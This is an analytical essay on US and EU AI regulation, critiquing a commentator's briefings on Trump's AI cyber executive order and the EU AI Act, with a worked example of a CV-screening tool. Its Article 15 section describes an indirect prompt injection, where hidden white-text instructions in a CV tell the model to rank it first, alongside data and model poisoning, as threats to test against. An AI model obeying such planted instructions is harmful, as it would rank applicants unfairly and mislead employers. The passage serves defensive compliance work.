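Anthropic's Mythos model made the question of whether AI policy should stay voluntary more urgent. In April 2026 the company said Mythos could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and restricted access to selected partners. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, officials briefly considered requiring licenses for the most powerful models, but the technology industry and others in the White House objected.

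Trump instead signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It gave CISA 30 days to issue binding directives on protecting civilian agencies' systems, and gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators could voluntarily work together to find software flaws and distribute patches.

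Biden's order required AI developers to report on models above a computing threshold. Under Trump's order, the director of the National Security Agency instead uses a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that the government may be able to widen or narrow its review without public notice.

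CSIS doubted that the order would change much, because most major developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release. A leaked draft had set the access period at 90 days, and CSIS thought the cut to 30 days was probably a compromise between officials worried about security and those sympathetic to the industry.

Hughes made a similar point in issue 100 of Resilient Cyber, which summarised his longer analysis, *The Vulnpocalypse Won't Wait for Interagency Coordination*. He noted that the order binds agencies but leaves "every meaningful obligation for the private sector entirely voluntary". He thought the case for light regulation "has merit", but worried about speed. By his account, AI has cut the time attackers need to exploit a flaw from months to hours, while organisations take a median of 43 days to fix flaws that CISA lists as already under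 attack.

That gap is alarming, but it is not a strong argument for binding rules on AI developers. Most of the 43 days pass at the organisations that have to install the fixes, and a rule for Anthropic or OpenAI would not make a hospital patch its servers sooner. The figures better support patching deadlines for critical infrastructure, or duties on software makers to ship fewer flaws, neither of which the order imposes on private companies.

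Hughes also wrote that the order "explicitly prohibits" mandatory licensing, which overstates the clause. The White House text provides only that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a licensing requirement. It does not stop the government from using its powers under other laws.

This distinction mattered within days, when the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argued that the result is licensing in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*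 (The Information, November 2026).

The order is therefore formally voluntary, but a developer that declines to cooperate cannot be sure its models will stay on the market. Customers are also at risk, since a company that had built its security monitoring on one of the withdrawn Anthropic models would have had to do without that model for nearly three weeks. CISOs who depend on a frontier model should have a tested replacement ready, ideally from another supplier.

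## Working out what the EU AI Act requires of a product

The EU AI Act is more likely than the other instruments Hughes covers to get an ordinary private company fined. In his December 2023 briefing, he rightly told CISOs to work out each product's risk level, but a single product can fall under several levels. He also left out the Act's cybersecurity requirement, which is the part a CISO is most likely to be responsible for.

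### The 2023 briefing beside the final Act

Negotiators reached their provisional agreement on 8 December 2023, according to Kudelski Security's *New European AI Regulation*. Hughes wrote two weeks later, without a final text, and most of his summary has proved accurate.

Hughes warned companies outside Europe that the Act would apply to them, much as the EU's data protection law had. He describes it as applying to all AI systems "developed, used, or sold in the EU". The final scope differs slightly. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act covers companies that supply AI systems in the EU, organisations based there that use them, and companies elsewhere whose systems produce output used in the EU. Developing a system in the EU is not enough by itself to bring it under the Act. Hughes also does not mention the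 exemptions for military systems, scientific research and most open-source software.

Hughes puts banned practices, such as manipulating people or exploiting vulnerable groups, at the top risk level. The next level is high-risk systems, which providers must assess and register in an EU database. His examples are critical infrastructure, law enforcement, biometrics and education, "among several others". The full list in the EU AI Act's *Annex III* also includes hiring, credit scoring, and pricing for life and health insurance, which are more likely to affect a private company than law enforcement is.

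The third level, limited risk, covers chatbots and systems that generate text or images. Their users have a right to know that AI is involved. Hughes also puts emotion recognition at this level. The Act requires that people be informed about it, but Annex III also lists it as high-risk.

For everything else, Hughes mentions only a voluntary code. The final Act has one duty that applies at every level. It originally required companies to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support that knowledge. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites the burden on smaller firms to explain the change.

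Under Article 99 of the EU AI Act, the maximum fine Hughes gives, €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, applies only to banned practices. The maximum is €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information. The higher of the two figures applies to a large company and the lower to a small or medium-sized one. A hiring-software company with a turnover of €20 million would therefore risk at most €600,000 for poor security, far less than a reader of the briefing would expect.

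Hughes also leaves out general-purpose models, the large models that other companies build products on. Their developers have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025. According to King & Spalding's *EU & UK AI Round-up* (2025), the Commission would enforce these duties with fines from August 2026, and developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is again 3% or €15 million, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*.

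### A CV-screening tool with a chatbot

Suppose a US software firm with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion sells a hiring tool to employers in Germany and Ireland. The tool reads CVs and gives recruiters a ranked shortlist. It also schedules interviews and has a chatbot that answers applicants' questions using another company's language model.

The Act applies because the firm sells the tool in the EU. It could still apply if the firm sold nothing in Europe and only used the tool to assess its own applicants there, as Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* warns US companies.

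Next, the firm needs to establish its role under the Act. It is the "provider", because it developed the tool and sells it under its own name. The employers are "deployers", meaning organisations that use a system, and the company behind the language model is the provider of a general-purpose model. Most of the duties for high-risk systems fall on the system's provider. The employers' duties are lighter and mainly involve following the provider's instructions, having a competent person oversee the tool, and keeping its logs. Hughes's list of questions for CISOs does not ask which role an organisation has, although a CISO at one of the employers would need to ask that first.

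The firm then has to classify each function. Ranking applicants is high-risk. The European Commission's draft guidelines give a nearly identical example, a tool that scores CVs and produces a "top 5" for recruiters who can override it. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* likewise warns employers that adding a human reviewer does not by itself change the classification. Scheduling interviews is exempt as a narrow procedural task because it has no influence on who gets the job.

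The chatbot is limited-risk as long as it only answers questions. If the firm lets it score applicants' answers, it becomes high-risk too, and a product manager could easily add that feature without telling the security team. The firm should also keep the three functions technically separate if it can. If it sells them as one system whose purpose includes ranking people, an authority may well treat the whole system as high-risk.

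| Function | Risk level | Main duties for the firm | Date they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking CVs | High | Technical requirements, including security; conformity assessment; registration | 2 December 2027 |
| Chatbot | Limited | Tell applicants they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Chatbot | Limited | Mark generated text so that software can detect it | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 if the chatbot was on sale before August |
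| Scheduling interviews | Exempt from the high-risk duties | Record why it is exempt | 2 December 2027 |

These dates come from the EU AI Act's *Article 113*, as amended in July 2026, and the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The ban on certain practices and the duty on staff knowledge have applied since February 2025. As adopted, the Act exempted high-risk systems that were on the market before their duties began, unless their design later changed significantly. A firm that regularly replaces the model behind its ranking may lose this exemption, because a new model could count as a significant design change.

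The firm's duties for the chatbot are fairly simple. It must tell applicants at the start of the first conversation that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. The Commission wants companies to read that exception narrowly. It also lists AI agents alongside chatbots as systems that need this notice, so agents are not exempt from the Act, despite Hughes's 2026 complaint that it never mentions them.

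The ranking function involves much more work. *Article 16* of the EU AI Act requires the firm to make sure the system meets the Act's technical requirements, which range from risk management and data quality to human oversight. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)* also lists a quality management system, documentation, logs, a conformity assessment before sale, a signed declaration, the CE mark and registration. Because the firm is outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there.

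Hughes correctly wrote that some providers assess themselves while others need a third party. Under Article 43, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, providers of hiring tools assess themselves, so no outside body has to check their security before they start selling.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires the system to be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" level throughout its life, and the firm to state its accuracy in the instructions. The system must also withstand outsiders who exploit its weaknesses to change its output. For example, an applicant might add an instruction to their CV, in white text on a white background, telling the model to rank it first. This is an indirect prompt injection, like the planted forum posts in the broadband example, but here every applicant has a motive to try it.

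Article 15 lists several other attacks. Data poisoning is tampering with the training data, for example by adding false hiring records. Model poisoning is tampering with a ready-made component the firm uses in training. A confidentiality attack on this tool could expose other people's CVs. If the tool keeps learning after launch, the firm must also deal with feedback loops. Employers who hire mostly from the tool's shortlists will produce records that seem to confirm its earlier choices, including any bias in them.

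The Act sets no pass mark for this requirement either. The Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks, but for now the firm has to set its own thresholds, as the broadband company did under NIST's framework. For example, the firm could hide instructions in 500 test CVs and delay the launch if any of them rises in the ranking. Unlike under NIST's framework, a national authority can demand the results and fine the firm if they are poor. Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* reports that the Digital Omnibus aligned this requirement with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for software and connected devices. The firm may therefore be able to use some of the same evidence for both laws.

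With a turnover of €2 billion, the firm could be fined up to 3%, or €60 million, for breaching Article 15 or the chatbot rules, and up to €20 million for misleading an authority. It could face the 7% Hughes mentions, or €140 million, only if it did something the Act bans, such as reading applicants' emotions from their faces in video interviews. When authorities set the amount, they must consider intent, cooperation, the number of people affected and the safeguards the firm had in place, so a CISO who keeps good test records could reduce the fine.

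### Hughes's case against the EU's approach

The 2023 briefing is neutral about whether the Act is a good idea, but by July 2025 Hughes was openly critical. In issue 55 of Resilient Cyber he wrote that the EU had, partly by its own admission, set out to be a "regulatory superpower", and that it seemed committed to this "regardless of the impact on economics or national security". In his essay on the AI Action Plan, also for Resilient Cyber, he wrote that the EU puts safety and security "(even if misperceived)" ahead of commercial innovation and speed.

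His evidence is mostly about money. European venture capital funds were on course for their weakest fundraising year in a decade, while the US accounted for 57% of the value of deals worldwide in 2024, an estimated $215.4 billion. His charts show how much larger American companies are, especially in technology. He also cited Vice President JD Vance's criticism of excessive AI regulation at the Paris AI summit, and a request from 46 of the EU's largest companies for a two-year pause in the Act.

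The figures show that Europe is behind, but not that the Act is the reason. None of its duties applied in 2024, and the expensive ones for high-risk systems still don't. Investors may have held back because they saw the rules coming, but Hughes offers no evidence of that. His deal figures also appear to cover all venture capital, not only AI. Fattahi (2025), in *EU's AI Regulatory Pivot*, compares AI investment directly and finds a roughly sixfold gap in 2024, €19 billion against $109 billion. But he treats both the gap and the loss of skilled people to other countries as structural, and doubts that changing the Act's procedures will close the gap.

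A better test would compare investment in uses the Act treats as high-risk, such as hiring, with investment in uses it barely regulates, before and after the Commission proposed the law in 2021. If money moved out of hiring software in Europe but not in the US, Hughes would have a much stronger case.

The 46 companies know their own costs, so their request deserves some weight, but they also stood to gain from a delay. In the same newsletter issue, Hughes argued that large companies are best able to cope with regulation, so it is odd to cite them as evidence of the harm it does.

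His argument about small companies is more convincing. Writing about US state laws, he cites the policy analyst Adam Thierer, who says a confusing patchwork of rules would hurt "Little Tech" most because big companies can afford to comply. Hughes says he has seen this happen with FedRAMP, where the cost of approval essentially locked out smaller firms with innovative products. The firm in the example can hire people to write its technical documentation, but a ten-person rival with a better tool might give up on Europe. Lower fines do little for the rival because its problem is the cost of complying.

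Critics of the Act also argue, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), that the EU's fixation on rules may deepen its industrial weaknesses and deter investment and talent. An opinion piece from the FII Institute says that the US medical AI company OpenEvidence withdrew from the EU and the UK because of regulatory risk. A company's decision to leave is more direct evidence than a chart of venture funding, but the AI Act does not apply in the UK, so it cannot fully explain the withdrawal.

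On the other side, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, bases the case for regulating on AI's potential to harm individuals and society, to which regulators elsewhere had mostly responded with voluntary ethics guidelines and recommendations. EU officials also deny that they are choosing safety over growth. According to The EU AI Act Newsletter (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, presents its support for European AI models and its changes to the Act's timetable as a single approach that manages risk while encouraging innovation. Some in industry agree, at least about security. IO+'s *Regulate to compete* quotes Nanna-Louise Linde, a vice-president at Microsoft, which can easily afford to comply, as saying that "good security is the foundation of innovation" because people only use technology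 they trust.

One of the better arguments for Article 15 comes from Hughes's own belief that companies will always put speed and revenue ahead of security. If he is right, the firm in the example won't voluntarily delay its launch to test for hidden instructions in CVs, especially since the people harmed are honest applicants who didn't choose the tool. A rule that binds every seller in the EU removes the advantage of skipping the test.

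He could fairly reply that the AI Act may still be a bad remedy that produces more paperwork than security. To make that case, he would need to look at the Act's security requirements, but he mentions none of them in the briefing, the newsletter issue or the essay. He also doesn't explain "even if misperceived", which presumably means that the rules protect people less than the EU thinks.

Hughes does not oppose all binding rules. In issue 55 he wanted the US federal government to take the lead with a "coherent, cohesive approach to AI regulation", so that companies would not face a different law in every state. The AI Act does roughly this for the EU's 27 member states. He therefore seems to disagree with the EU about how much to regulate and how soon.

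### From "no pause" to the Digital Omnibus

Hughes took the Commission's refusal to delay the Act as a sign of its commitment to regulation. He quoted its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, who said in July 2025, "There is no grace period. There is no pause." The Commission's position was already less firm than that. A month earlier, Virkkunen had kept open the option of delaying parts of the Act if the supporting standards and guidance came late, Roccia reported in *A view from Brussels*.

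On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules. Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) gives the maximum delay as 16 months, to allow for late standards and other support tools. Parliament and the Council agreed to a version with fixed dates, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties for hiring tools would have begun six days later but were moved back by 16 months. Those for AI in products such as medical devices were moved back by a year, to August 2028.

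In the text of the Omnibus, lawmakers blamed the retreat on late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments, which had made compliance harder than expected. Fattahi attributes it to pressure from the US and competition from China, which is closer to Hughes's view. Both explanations are plausible. Companies could hardly prepare without the standards, but the Commission already knew about that problem when it ruled out a pause.

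The Omnibus extended some of the relief for small companies to somewhat larger ones and narrowed the definition of a safety component, but it also banned AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent. The Verfassungsblog post *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (September 2026) argues that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". That description is about right for the firm in the example, which has more time to meet largely the same requirements.

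Hughes does not appear to have commented on the Omnibus. A CISO who relied on his July 2025 newsletter would think that the high-risk duties were already in force. Assuming that the EU had postponed everything would be a worse mistake, because since 2 August 2026 the firm has had to tell applicants that they are talking to a chatbot.
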